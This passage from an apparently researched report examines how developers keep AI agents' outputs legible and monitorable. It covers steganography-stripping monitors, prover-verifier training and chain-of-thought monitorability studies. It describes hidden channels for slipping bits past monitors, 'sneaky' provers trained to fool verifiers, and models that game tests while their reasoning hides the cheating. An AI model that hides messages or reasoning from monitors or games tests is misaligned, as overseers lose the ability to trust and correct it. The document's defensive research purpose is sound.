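Outgoing text passes through ten stages. The first makes changes that Metere considers lossless, such as deleting invisible characters and putting the fields of structured data into a standard order. It takes effect as soon as a developer installs the monitor. Other stages standardise the spacing, replace synonyms with a single word or have a model rephrase the message. Since these can damage legitimate text, they initially only record the changes they would have made, and the developer turns them on for one destination at a time.

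In this default mode, the monitor reduced the capacity of the tested text channels by 60.2% on average. It left four channels completely open, so a developer who keeps the default settings is warned of every attempt to use them but is not protected. With every stage enforced, the reduction was 100%.

Even the supposedly lossless stage can cause false positives. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate parts of a word, and many emoji depend on another, though Metere argues that such characters have no legitimate use in an agent's text. The stage also replaces letters that resemble Latin ones, which could corrupt ordinary Russian. A company with international customers would need exceptions for each language. Metere's tests measure how much hidden information gets through, but not how often the monitor spoils ordinary messages.

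#### The budget for hidden bits

The monitor gives each destination a budget of hidden bits that refills at a steady rate. It estimates the most hidden bits a suspicious passage could carry and deducts that number from the budget. A string in base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, can carry up to six bits per character, so 100 characters would use 600 bits. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

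This limits total leakage to each recipient even when the monitor doesn't know the code. But the estimates are deliberately high, so a legitimate attachment can use up the budget and hold up the messages after it. An agent that can write to ten destinations has ten budgets, so the developer should also set an overall limit if the recipients might pool what they receive.

#### What a measured capacity of zero means

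Metere wrote 15 programs that hid random bits in text, images and sound, each with a decoder that tried to recover them after the monitor had done its work. If X is the hidden bit and Y is the decoder's answer, the residual capacity per bit sent is their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

This measure is one bit if the decoder is always right and zero if its answers are unrelated to the hidden bits. Metere uses it instead of the decoder's accuracy because a decoder that only guesses will rarely score exactly 50% in a limited sample, which makes a closed channel look slightly open. A small statistical correction removes most of the remaining bias.

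With every stage enforced, capacity fell to zero on every channel except the average brightness of an image. A sender can convey information by making some images lighter than others, and the monitor could stop this completely only by giving every image the same average brightness, which would ruin them. Instead, it rounds the average to one of eight levels, which limits the channel to three bits (log₂ 8) per image. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take 86 images.

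The zero measurements apply only to the programs and decoders that Metere tested. A better decoder might recover something from the same output, so the measurements are a lower limit on what could leak. The upper limit is log₂ M, where M is the number of different outputs the monitor can release.

For images, the two limits are far apart. Each pixel stores red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. The monitor rounds each value to one of 64 levels, which leaves 18 bits per pixel instead of 24. A small image of 128 by 128 pixels could still take 2^294,912 different forms, so the upper limit is 294,912 bits, only a quarter less than before rounding. Most of those forms would look nothing like a sensible chart, so a message that has to stay unnoticed could carry far less. Metere's test doesn't show where the true figure lies between zero and the upper limit.

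### Media signed by a trusted tool

Metere's monitor alters every image and recording that lacks a valid attestation. The attestation must carry a trusted tool's signature, match the exact contents of the file and specify a type of media that the developer has authorised, such as charts or synthetic speech. The monitor doesn't try to classify files as innocent or suspicious, because data can be turned into an ordinary-looking picture or audible tones, and a careful sender can imitate whatever feature a classifier relies on. A classifier would also flag some real music.

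Signed files pass through unchanged, which eliminates false positives for those tools, but the developer must trust the tools and their keys. Metere reduces the risk of a stolen key by having a separate service create a new key each time a tool starts. The tool can request signatures from the service but never holds the private key. Metere acknowledges that someone who takes over the tool can still get anything signed until the tool restarts.

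A tool that works perfectly can also sign a hidden message, because it draws what the agent asks for. Suppose a charting tool lets the agent choose any of 16.7 million colours for each of ten bars. Each choice can carry 24 bits, so one chart can carry 240 bits, almost enough for a 256-bit encryption key, and the signature exempts the chart from any clean-up. The developer can prevent this by having the tool accept only an approved sales table and apply a fixed layout and colours, so that the monitor has to check only the table.

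Under the Australian rules for secret networks, a trustworthy source reviews the data before signing it, so the signature records a decision that this particular file may leave. Metere's signature only records which tool made the file. It can justify leaving the pixels unchanged, but someone still has to decide whether the recipient should see the picture.

### The cost in image quality

Metere compared 19 settings and chose 64 colour levels. The table shows five of the settings. The middle columns give the share of hidden bits that a decoder read correctly, where 50% is no better than guessing.

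| Levels per colour | Bits hidden in the faintest differences | Bits hidden in slightly larger differences | Largest change to a colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no change) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 128 | 50.0% | 100% | 1 |
| 64 | 50.6% | 50.0% | 2 |
| 32 | 50.8% | 51.3% | 4 |
| 16 | 52.4% | 52.5% | 8 |

At 64 levels, the average change was 1.00 out of 255. A common measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which depends on the mean squared change (MSE):

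PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

If a quarter of the changes are 0, half are 1 and a quarter are 2, the MSE is 1.5 and the PSNR is about 46 decibels. People can rarely see a difference when the PSNR is above 40. Metere made this comparison on only one artificial image, a smooth blend of colours with one yellow patch. The default setting leaves larger colour differences intact, and each further step towards removing them roughly doubles the worst change.

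Other researchers have tested image clean-up without using Metere's product. *Image Sterilization to Prevent LSB-based Steganographic Transmission* (2010) reports restoring 76% to 91% of the pixels that a hidden message had altered. The remaining 9% to 24% could be enough to carry a short message with a lot of repetition. In Route Fifty's *Rooting out hidden code in media files* (2016), a researcher at the security company Endgame recommended recompressing every incoming image because hidden content might be too hard to detect. Morley warns in *Steganography*, a paper from the file-security company Glasswall, that common methods of this kind significantly degrade the picture.

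Neural networks may reduce the damage. *SUDS* (2023) tested one against three ways of hiding one picture inside another. None of the decoders could then recover a recognisable hidden picture, and the paper rates the quality of the cleaned images as high. But a month later, *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (2023) described SUDS's ability to preserve images as limited and proposed using a diffusion model, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it. A model that redraws a picture may also invent details, which matters little in a decorative photograph but could change a digit in a chart.

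Making a hidden picture unrecognisable also does not necessarily reduce capacity to zero. A badly blurred picture can still convey a few bits, such as whether the original was mostly light or dark.

### Files that a monitor cannot alter

Some artifacts lose their value if the monitor changes them at all. Changing one byte of a digitally signed contract, for example, invalidates the signature. OPSWAT's *Advanced configurations*, part of the manual for a commercial file-rebuilding product, describes an option to skip signed Word documents. Skipping them is reasonable only if the monitor also verifies who signed them, since an agent with its own key could otherwise exempt any document by signing it. GCSB requires agencies to validate the signature on any signed data before exporting it from a classified system.

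Medical scans and scientific measurements are difficult to rebuild because small differences may be the information the recipient needs. A CT scan typically records about 4,000 levels of density. Rounding these to 64 levels would make each step about 64 units wide, but grey and white matter in the brain differ by only about ten units. Finer rounding might be safe, but a radiologist would have to confirm that for each kind of diagnosis, and it would leave more room for a hidden message.

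The monitor can still rebuild the packaging of such a file by removing unnecessary fields and copying every measurement exactly. It can also compare a forwarded scan with the hospital's original, or rerun the program that calculated the data. Neither check works when the agent has used its own judgement, for example to outline a tumour. Small variations in the outline could carry hidden bits, and smoothing them could change the treatment.

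## Experiments on training models to give checkable answers

Paraphrasers and file rebuilders work on an output after the agent has produced it, but a developer can also train the model to produce outputs that are easier to check. The retailer's agent, for example, might learn to write plain code with an explanation that a cheap monitor can follow. Most experiments on this use school maths, because researchers need problems with known answers.

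### The prover-verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. The large model (the prover) writes a solution, and the small model (the verifier) scores how likely it is to be correct. Both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

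The researchers wanted the pair to have two properties. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including one from an equally capable prover that is trying to fool it. If v(x,z) is the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for a solution z to a problem x, then for every problem

- completeness: the prover's z is correct, and v(x,z) = 1
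- soundness: if any such prover's z′ is incorrect, then v(x,z′) = 0

Neural networks can only approximate this. The training repeats three steps:

1. Train a verifier on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it scores the correct ones higher.
2. Tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and train it by reinforcement learning. In the helpful role it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that the verifier rates highly.
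3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with a fresh verifier.

The sneaky role trains the verifier on errors designed to get past it. In later rounds, the prover needed more training to find such errors, and they became subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while the only flaw in a later one was a sentence wrongly translated into an equation.

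Small changes to the rewards changed the results a lot. One version gave the prover a fixed penalty whenever its answer didn't suit its role. The helpful and sneaky solutions then remained easy to tell apart by style, so the verifier could probably score them without checking the maths. Another version dropped the roles and rewarded the prover for any solution the verifier scored highly. This made the verifiers somewhat harder to fool, but people judged the solutions no more accurately from one round to the next. The human test was a small pilot with design flaws, so this result is only suggestive. Still, it gives developers a reason not to assume that training a model purely for a monitor's approval will make its answers easier for people to check.

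The verifier's size mattered too. Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's answers rambled. With equal compute, the prover's answers were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases. If the limits are real, a monitor that stays the same size while the agents grow will eventually be too weak for this kind of training.

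### The legibility tax

For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It reached about 80% accuracy, against about 60% for the checkable prover, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the checkable prover improved half as much as the one trained only for correctness. Given both papers' figures, the starting accuracy would have been roughly 40%.

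Kirchner and colleagues called the lost accuracy a legibility tax, the performance a model loses when it must produce outputs that a weaker checker can follow. They cited a 2022 essay on the costs of alignment by Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper.

Giving up those 20 points produced solutions that people could check. The prover trained for correctness wrote longer solutions as training went on, because it solved each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. OpenAI reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. With the checkable prover, the judges became faster and more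 accurate from round to round, and by the end they did as well as they had on the model's solutions before training.

This result is encouraging for a legibility rule because the training used only a small model as the checker, yet the solutions also became easier for people to check. But the problems were easy, and the reviewers had only 45 seconds. With ten minutes, they might have judged the long solutions better, which would make the model's loss of accuracy from legibility training look less worthwhile.

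The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model given different instructions, so a developer who deploys the helpful prover deploys a model that has also been trained to write convincing errors. In the pilot study, ten people became worse at spotting the model's sneaky solutions over successive rounds. Training separate models for the two roles would be safer, and Kirchner and colleagues did train separate sneaky provers to test their verifiers.

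### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected they had overstated the legibility tax. Their prover used the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, but good rough work can look very different from a good explanation. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution.

Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They first trained a solver, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, solely to get the right answer. Then, without training the solver further, they trained a translator, based on the same model, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier could check them. A sneaky translator, which knew the true answer, wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers. Training ran for eight rounds on 16,000 school maths problems. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 other problems.

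| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This was partly because the translator's instructions included the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, but they observed that the translations became shorter and more structured.

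One of the paper's examples suggests that shorter solutions weren't always easier to check. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the translator correctly gives 42 for the first day and 126 for the second, then states the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

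The solver was also wrong on 43% of the problems, and a faithful translator has to keep the wrong answer. Ideally, the translation would make the mistake easier to see. To encourage this, Kim and Lee penalised translations that made a wrong answer unusually convincing, but they report average verifier scores rather than how often the verifier caught the mistakes. In a preliminary run with a verifier of half a billion parameters, legibility improved little.

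The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the advantage of using a translator, because Kim and Lee's single model had to write its proof without any rough working. They acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of its low score.

Even so, the result suggests that much of the original loss of accuracy came from requiring one text to be both correct and easy to check. For school maths, a developer can probably keep nearly full accuracy and get legibility by adding a second model, which takes time to run. I expect this to help less with an agent's code. The answer to a maths problem is a number, which the translator can copy while changing everything around it. A program is itself the answer, so a translator that makes it clearer may break it, as many of the models that refactored Python did. A fast program can also be inherently harder to follow than a slow one,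 and then the developer has to give up either speed or clarity, whichever model writes the code.

### The price of a single language

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into a different legibility problem when it trained a model called R1-Zero mainly on whether its answers were correct. The model's working was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the company added a language-consistency reward:

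reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

DeepSeek rewarded its model for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the right language, so a thousand words with 50 in the wrong language would earn 0.95. This was added directly to the model's other rewards. To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained a smaller model with and without the reward. The version without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the language consistent, with comparable maths scores and slightly lower coding scores.

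*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger loss from forcing a model to use one language. The researchers took a model that had already learned to mix English and Chinese and blocked its English words while it answered maths problems in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). But blocking English improved accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The model apparently reasoned better in Chinese on those questions but tended to switch to English anyway.

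The 5.6-point loss is a poor estimate of how much a language reward would reduce performance, because Li and colleagues stopped a finished model from mixing languages, while DeepSeek's model could adapt during training. The loss also depends on the language. The model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts but only 0.6% of those to English prompts, so a developer who wants English reasoning might lose almost no performance.

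The loss of accuracy can be larger for other languages. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that removing the language reward made a small multilingual model more accurate, but the model then answered every question in English. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that restricting a model's reasoning to Latin or Chinese script significantly improved its results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. A developer in Cairo may therefore do better to let the model reason in English and translate the working for reviewers, though a monitor that reads both languages would not need the translation.

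### Reasoning that only looks readable

A language reward can also train a model to pass the language detector without making its reasoning readable. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning was often full of Chinese and English words, with just enough of the required language to pass the check.

The same thing can happen, more dangerously, when a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can keep misbehaving while its reasoning reveals less of the misbehaviour. This is the main objection to obtaining legibility by training, because the developer may take the cleaner reasoning as evidence that the model has improved.

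In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model to pass the tests it could see while avoiding a monitor's objections, and picked a version that hid its cheating well. This version cheated in 86.3% of its answers, writing programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A monitor that read its reasoning flagged a smaller share of the cheating answers (1.4%) than of the others (2.9%).

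#### Problems without a monitor

Training can damage legibility even when nobody rewards or penalises the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gave three models rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times too much, while their reasoning mostly discussed staying within the limit. Across three tasks, a monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating. A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained clues, such as a draft of a faulty program.

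Yan and Hewitt mention related findings that reasoning can become less informative because the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, because rewards for the two conflict, or because a developer accidentally lets the grader see the reasoning.

Shortening a model's reasoning to cut computing costs can also make the reasoning less legible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues rewarded an open OpenAI model for shorter reasoning. After 200 training steps, a judge's rating of the reasoning for completeness and readability had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. A developer who tracked only accuracy and computing costs would miss this modest loss.

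Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that ordinary training for correct answers sometimes makes reasoning more informative, though the effect depends heavily on the training data. Better reasoning performance did not by itself make reasoning more transparent, so a developer has to measure legibility separately during training.

### Repairing the reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues also tried to undo the damage without using a monitor. They rewarded the model when its reasoning helped to predict its output, which raises the conditional mutual information I(Z;O|X). For each problem, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward for one output is

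r = log [P(output given its own reasoning) / average P(output given each piece of reasoning)]

Suppose a program has an 80% chance of appearing after its own reasoning, and chances of 20%, 10% and 10% of appearing after three other pieces of reasoning. The average of the four is 30%, so the ratio is about 2.7 and the reward is positive. If the program were equally likely after all four, the ratio would be 1 and the reward zero, because the reasoning would give no information about which program the model was going to write.

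A model could raise this reward by inventing a private code that linked its reasoning to its outputs. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. The table shows the effect on the cheating model.

| Training | Answers that cheat | Correct answers | Cheating flagged | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
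| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The full method reduced undetected cheating from about 85 answers in 100 to about 17, while longer reasoning alone had little effect. Most of the reduction came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cases. Without the penalty, the monitor caught more cheating, but false positives rose to 20.1% and the model wrote far fewer correct programs.

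The same method partly reversed the loss of legibility caused by rewarding short reasoning. On the science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost rating and kept 80% of the saved tokens. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues caution that they don't yet know how well such gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring.

In another approach, Yan and Hewitt gave a language model examples of outputs with their rewards and asked it to describe what was being rewarded. They then trained the original model again with this description in half of its prompts, and taught it to reason the same way without the description. The monitor then flagged 85% of the cheating, up from 18%, and some models wrote openly that they needed to produce a faulty program.

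The models still cheated in 79% of cases, down from 87%, because the reward still favoured cheating. The monitor also raised more false alarms about models that had learned from a correct reward. The description may be more useful to the developer than to the model, because a developer who reads that the reward favours programs that fail a test can correct the reward.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed many training techniques for keeping reasoning readable but tested few of them. It also warns of a "monitorability tax", a reduction in performance or training efficiency.

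### Rewriting without feedback

A developer can avoid the main objection by having a paraphraser or translator rewrite outputs after the model has finished. The original model is not rewarded for looking readable, so it has no incentive to hide its reasons. Kirchner and colleagues gave this as one reason to prefer a translator, since pressure on the chain of thought could encourage a model to conceal its intentions.

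Kim and Lee trained their translator to convince a verifier, so it could still learn to hide the flaws in a weak argument. A developer can limit this by keeping the solver's original working and letting the monitor compare it with the translation. Rewriting also can't restore information that the model left out. If the retailer's agent never mentions that it skipped the tests, a paraphraser will produce a clear report that also omits this.

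The reply also depends on keeping the monitor's results out of training, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose the retailer trains its next agent on every code change that the monitor approved. That agent would learn from any cheating the monitor missed, even though nobody meant to train against the monitor.

Anthropic has made mistakes of this general kind. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research criticises the company for accidentally letting training put pressure on its models' visible reasoning more than once. Redwood warns that later models could partly inherit the habit of obscuring their reasoning if they learn from the affected ones. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, and says it doesn't consider the incidents typical of the company's safety work. A developer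 whose safety case does depend on legibility would need to record where all its training data came from and exclude anything the monitor had selected, scored or rewritten.

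## Experiments on restricting formats, code and messages between agents

A developer can also enforce legibility by restricting what an agent may send, for example by allowing only text, a fixed format or source code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department in August 2026, warns that this kind of legibility may reduce performance, because agents may plan and coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that people can't read. It also argues that training for capability can erode legibility. Experiments on messages, output formats and code give a rough idea of how much performance is lost.

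### What agents can send instead of text

When a language model reads a text, it turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates it layer by layer. At each layer it also stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. If two agents run on the same model, the second can attach the first one's cache to its own and continue as if it had processed the first agent's text itself.

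Text carries much less information than a model's cache. For each token it writes, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary but outputs only one. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each choice can carry at most about 17 bits. Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*, put the cache of one small model, Qwen 3 8B, at 144 kibibytes per token, or about 1.2 million bits. Much of that is redundant, because anyone with the same model can recompute the cache of a known text. But a monitor that can't read the cache has to assume it could carry up to 70,000 times as much information per token as text.

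Some of the extra content is useful. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) gave a model worked examples before a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it was given only the questions. The vectors for the question evidently held information from the examples that the question's own words don't contain.

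### The gain in speed

The figures Scribner reported for wordless agents come from LatentMAS, a system that Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a problem in turn. Each passes its cache to the next, and only the solver writes text. The table compares this arrangement with the same four agents exchanging text and with one model working alone.

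| Test and model | Accuracy: alone / text / cache | Seconds per run: alone / text / cache |
|---|---|---|
| School science, Qwen3-4B | 89.2% / 90.0% / 92.3% | 97 / 1,579 / 260 |
| School maths, Qwen3-4B | 82.4% / 89.8% / 88.2% | 469 / 1,970 / 375 |
| Medical exam, Qwen3-8B | 53.0% / 75.0% / 75.3% | 476 / 1,923 / 928 |
| Graduate science, Qwen3-8B | 39.9% / 43.4% / 45.5% | 813 / 5,771 / 854 |

The 14.6% gain in accuracy that Scribner quoted is relative to a single model. Compared with agents that exchanged text, the average gain was 2.8% in this arrangement and 4.6% in another. The gain in speed over text was much larger, at four times or slightly more. But the single model was usually faster still, so part of the delay that seems to come from text comes from using four agents.

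Text is slow because a model writes it one token at a time. In a test by Fu and colleagues, two small models took 1,596 milliseconds to answer a question together, and the sender spent 1,312 milliseconds of that writing an 80-token message. Combining the two models' caches instead took 90 milliseconds and cut the total to 445 milliseconds. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) reports that a receiver began its answer 12.2 times sooner with a cache than with a text message, although a single model began about 18 times sooner.

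### The gain in accuracy

Cache-to-Cache uses a small trained network to translate one model's cache for another. With one pair of models, average accuracy on four tests was 48.0%, compared with 42.6% when the models exchanged text. Accuracy was still 46.4% when the receiver got a cache from a copy of itself, so about 3.8 of the 5.4 points gained didn't depend on receiving a different model's cache. The researchers had also trained the network on 500,000 examples, while the models that exchanged text had no such training.

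In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether the receiver uses the content of a cache by replacing each cache in LatentMAS with one from a different question. On standard maths, science and medical tests, this changed the accuracy of three Qwen models by about 1.5 points at most. On the medical questions, using another question's cache lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while filling the cache with zeros lowered it by 14.7. The receiver apparently needed a well-formed cache but made little use of the information specific to the question.

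The result was very different when the sender had facts that the receiver lacked. Cheng and his coauthors gave the sender an invented list of names and code words and asked the receiver about it. Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly with the right cache, and about 24% with a cache from an irrelevant list. Cache-to-Cache failed this test, answering 23% correctly whether the cache was the right one or not. When the researchers put the facts in the receiver's prompt as text, it answered nearly every question correctly. This was only a check that the task was possible, but it suggests that agents can pass on short facts in words without losing anything.

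Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found a larger benefit from the messages' content. On a set of harder maths problems, LatentMAS messages raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points. Messages taken from a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so the content accounted for the other 6.7.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, made the fairest comparison between sending text and sending a cache. Each agent first answered alone, and the researchers kept these answers fixed. Each agent then reconsidered its answer with another agent's full written reasoning, a LatentMAS-style cache or no message. On four tests, the estimated accuracy with text and with the cache differed by at most 1.3 points, and text was ahead on three. Reconsidering without a message was almost as accurate as reconsidering with either.

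#### Long documents

The strongest evidence for sending vectors instead of text comes from tasks where no agent can read everything. Rossi and colleagues gave three agents different Wikipedia pages, at least 120,000 tokens in all, and had a fourth agent answer a question about them. In the text version, the three agents sent written reports. In CacheBack, they sent parts of their internal state, selected according to the fourth agent's question. With Qwen 3 8B, CacheBack raised accuracy from 40.7% to 55.3% and cut the median time from 612 seconds to 192. Across four model families, it raised accuracy by 7 to 21 points and was 1.3 to 8 times faster. The test used only 50 questions, but the gains were consistent.

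Developers might be able to keep some of this under a legibility rule. Most of what CacheBack selects corresponds to words in the source pages, and Rossi and colleagues note that the sender could transmit those words as token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens in the vocabulary. A monitor can turn token IDs back into text. The message would then consist mainly of excerpts, which the sender doesn't have to compose, plus a few vectors that have no equivalent in words. Nobody has measured how well the system works without those vectors, but a developer who wants fast, readable messages could start by having agents quote their sources instead of summarising them.

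How much communicating in text slows agents down also depends on the job. Rossi and colleagues expect avoiding text to save the most when several agents must send long findings before work can continue. It would save little for an agent that edits files and runs tests before returning a short message. The retailer's agent works this way, so requiring it to write in English would hardly slow it down.

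### Whether a monitor could read the vectors

A developer could allow vector messages if a monitor had a reliable way to interpret them. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) describes a tool that detected 93.1% of messages in which researchers had swapped one fact for another, and wrongly flagged 5.07% of ordinary messages. At a stricter setting, it detected 83.9% and wrongly flagged 0.93%. Simpler methods could barely tell the altered messages from the ordinary ones. This is progress, but the facts came from invented scenarios in which the researchers knew what to look for. A company whose agents sent 10,000 ordinary messages a day would get about 500 false alarms at the first setting and 93 at the second.

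*HyLaT* (2026) proposes that agents send short, critical signals as text and the details as vectors. This is efficient, but it doesn't satisfy a rule that every output be legible, because the monitor can read only the text.

A text requirement would disrupt few products today. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, observe that today's agents communicate in text, and Fu and colleagues describe the two best-known standards for connecting agents and tools, MCP and A2A, as text protocols. No widely used product appears to rely on vector messages between agents. Many AI services store and reuse caches to avoid processing the same text twice, but *Beyond tokens* (2026) points out that this alone isn't a richer way of communicating. A legibility rule can allow this reuse as long as the monitor has the text and can recompute the cache from it.

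### Required output formats

A developer can restrict text further by requiring a format such as JSON, a standard way of writing labelled data. One way to enforce this is constrained decoding, in which a program blocks every token that would break the format. If A is the set of permitted tokens, the probability of choosing a permitted token t becomes

P′(t) = P(t) / Σ P(a)

where the sum runs over all tokens a in A. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to starting with "Let's work this out" and 5% to an opening bracket. If the format allows only the bracket, its probability rises to 100%, and the model has to start filling in fields before it has worked anything out.

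A strict format makes an output easier to check and limits how much information it can hide. A field with four permitted values, for example, can carry at most two bits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that each handoff between agents include a readable form stating the objective, the sender, the receiver and the delegated task. It also warns that free-form messages give confidential data more ways to leak.

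*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats, especially a JSON mode, could make models worse at reasoning, although they improved accuracy on classification tasks. The order of the fields partly explained the worse reasoning. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put its answer before its reasoning in every JSON response, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

Will Kurt of .txt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software, replied in November 2024 that the paper's prompts for structured output gave the models less information than its other prompts. When he gave a small Llama model equally informative prompts, it scored one to four percentage points higher on three reasoning tasks with structured output than without it. Kurt's company had an interest in this result, but later research supports his main point. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that constrained models consistently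 outperformed unconstrained ones when the prompt asked for the same format that the software enforced, though reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning freely.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the harm from format restrictions to making a model fill in the format before it has finished reasoning. The paper tested written requests for JSON, built-in JSON modes and forced function calls, in which a model must respond with a command to a tool. In each case, performance recovered when the model could reason freely first. Without that step, models with spare capacity still coped with the format, while weaker ones performed much worse. The experiments covered only maths.

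A developer can therefore avoid most of the loss by letting the agent reason in ordinary text and then fill in the form. This takes longer because the agent writes more. The monitor can read the reasoning and withhold it from the recipient, so the agent can't use the extra text to send the recipient a hidden message.

### Readable code

Requiring source code sacrifices little efficiency when a standard tool can produce the efficient version from it. The readable version of jQuery 3.7.1, a popular JavaScript library, is about 285 kilobytes, and the minified version is about 88. If the agent submits the readable version and the monitor runs the minifier, the website's visitors still download the smaller file. Similarly, the agent can submit source code instead of machine code if an ordinary compiler's output is fast enough.

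Readable programs sometimes also perform better than opaque ones. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. One of its programs, a function only a few lines long, helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and because engineers could more easily interpret, debug and predict it.

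These successes don't show that readable programs are usually better. AlphaEvolve searches for programs, so it succeeds only on problems that have readable solutions, and Google had reason to publicise its best results.

In other cases, the faster program was much harder to read. AlphaEvolve also edited the low-level code that a compiler had generated for FlashAttention, a central calculation in many language models, and made it 32% faster. Engineers normally read such code only to find bugs. A rule that allowed only ordinary source code would have prevented this improvement, unless the same change could have been made in the source. Losing a 32% speedup on a central calculation would be expensive for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing.

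Hand-tuned code can have an even greater advantage. In July 2025 FFmpeg's developers reported that they had made one function in the widely used video program about 100 times as fast as the plain C version by writing it in assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions. The function is part of a little-used filter, so the whole program gained far less.

Researchers can sometimes recover a readable version afterwards. In 2023 DeepMind's AlphaDev searched directly for sequences of machine instructions and found ways to sort short lists up to 70% faster and lists of more than 250,000 items about 1.7% faster. The researchers then translated the results into C++, and the translated code became part of a standard software library.

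When translation isn't possible, the agent can submit a slow, readable version along with the fast one, ideally with the proof of equivalence that de Moura suggests. FFmpeg does something similar, but instead of a proof it uses a tool that tests whether its assembly functions give the same results as the C versions. Tests alone can miss rare differences, so a developer should rely on them only where the extra speed is worth the risk.

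### The pressure from training

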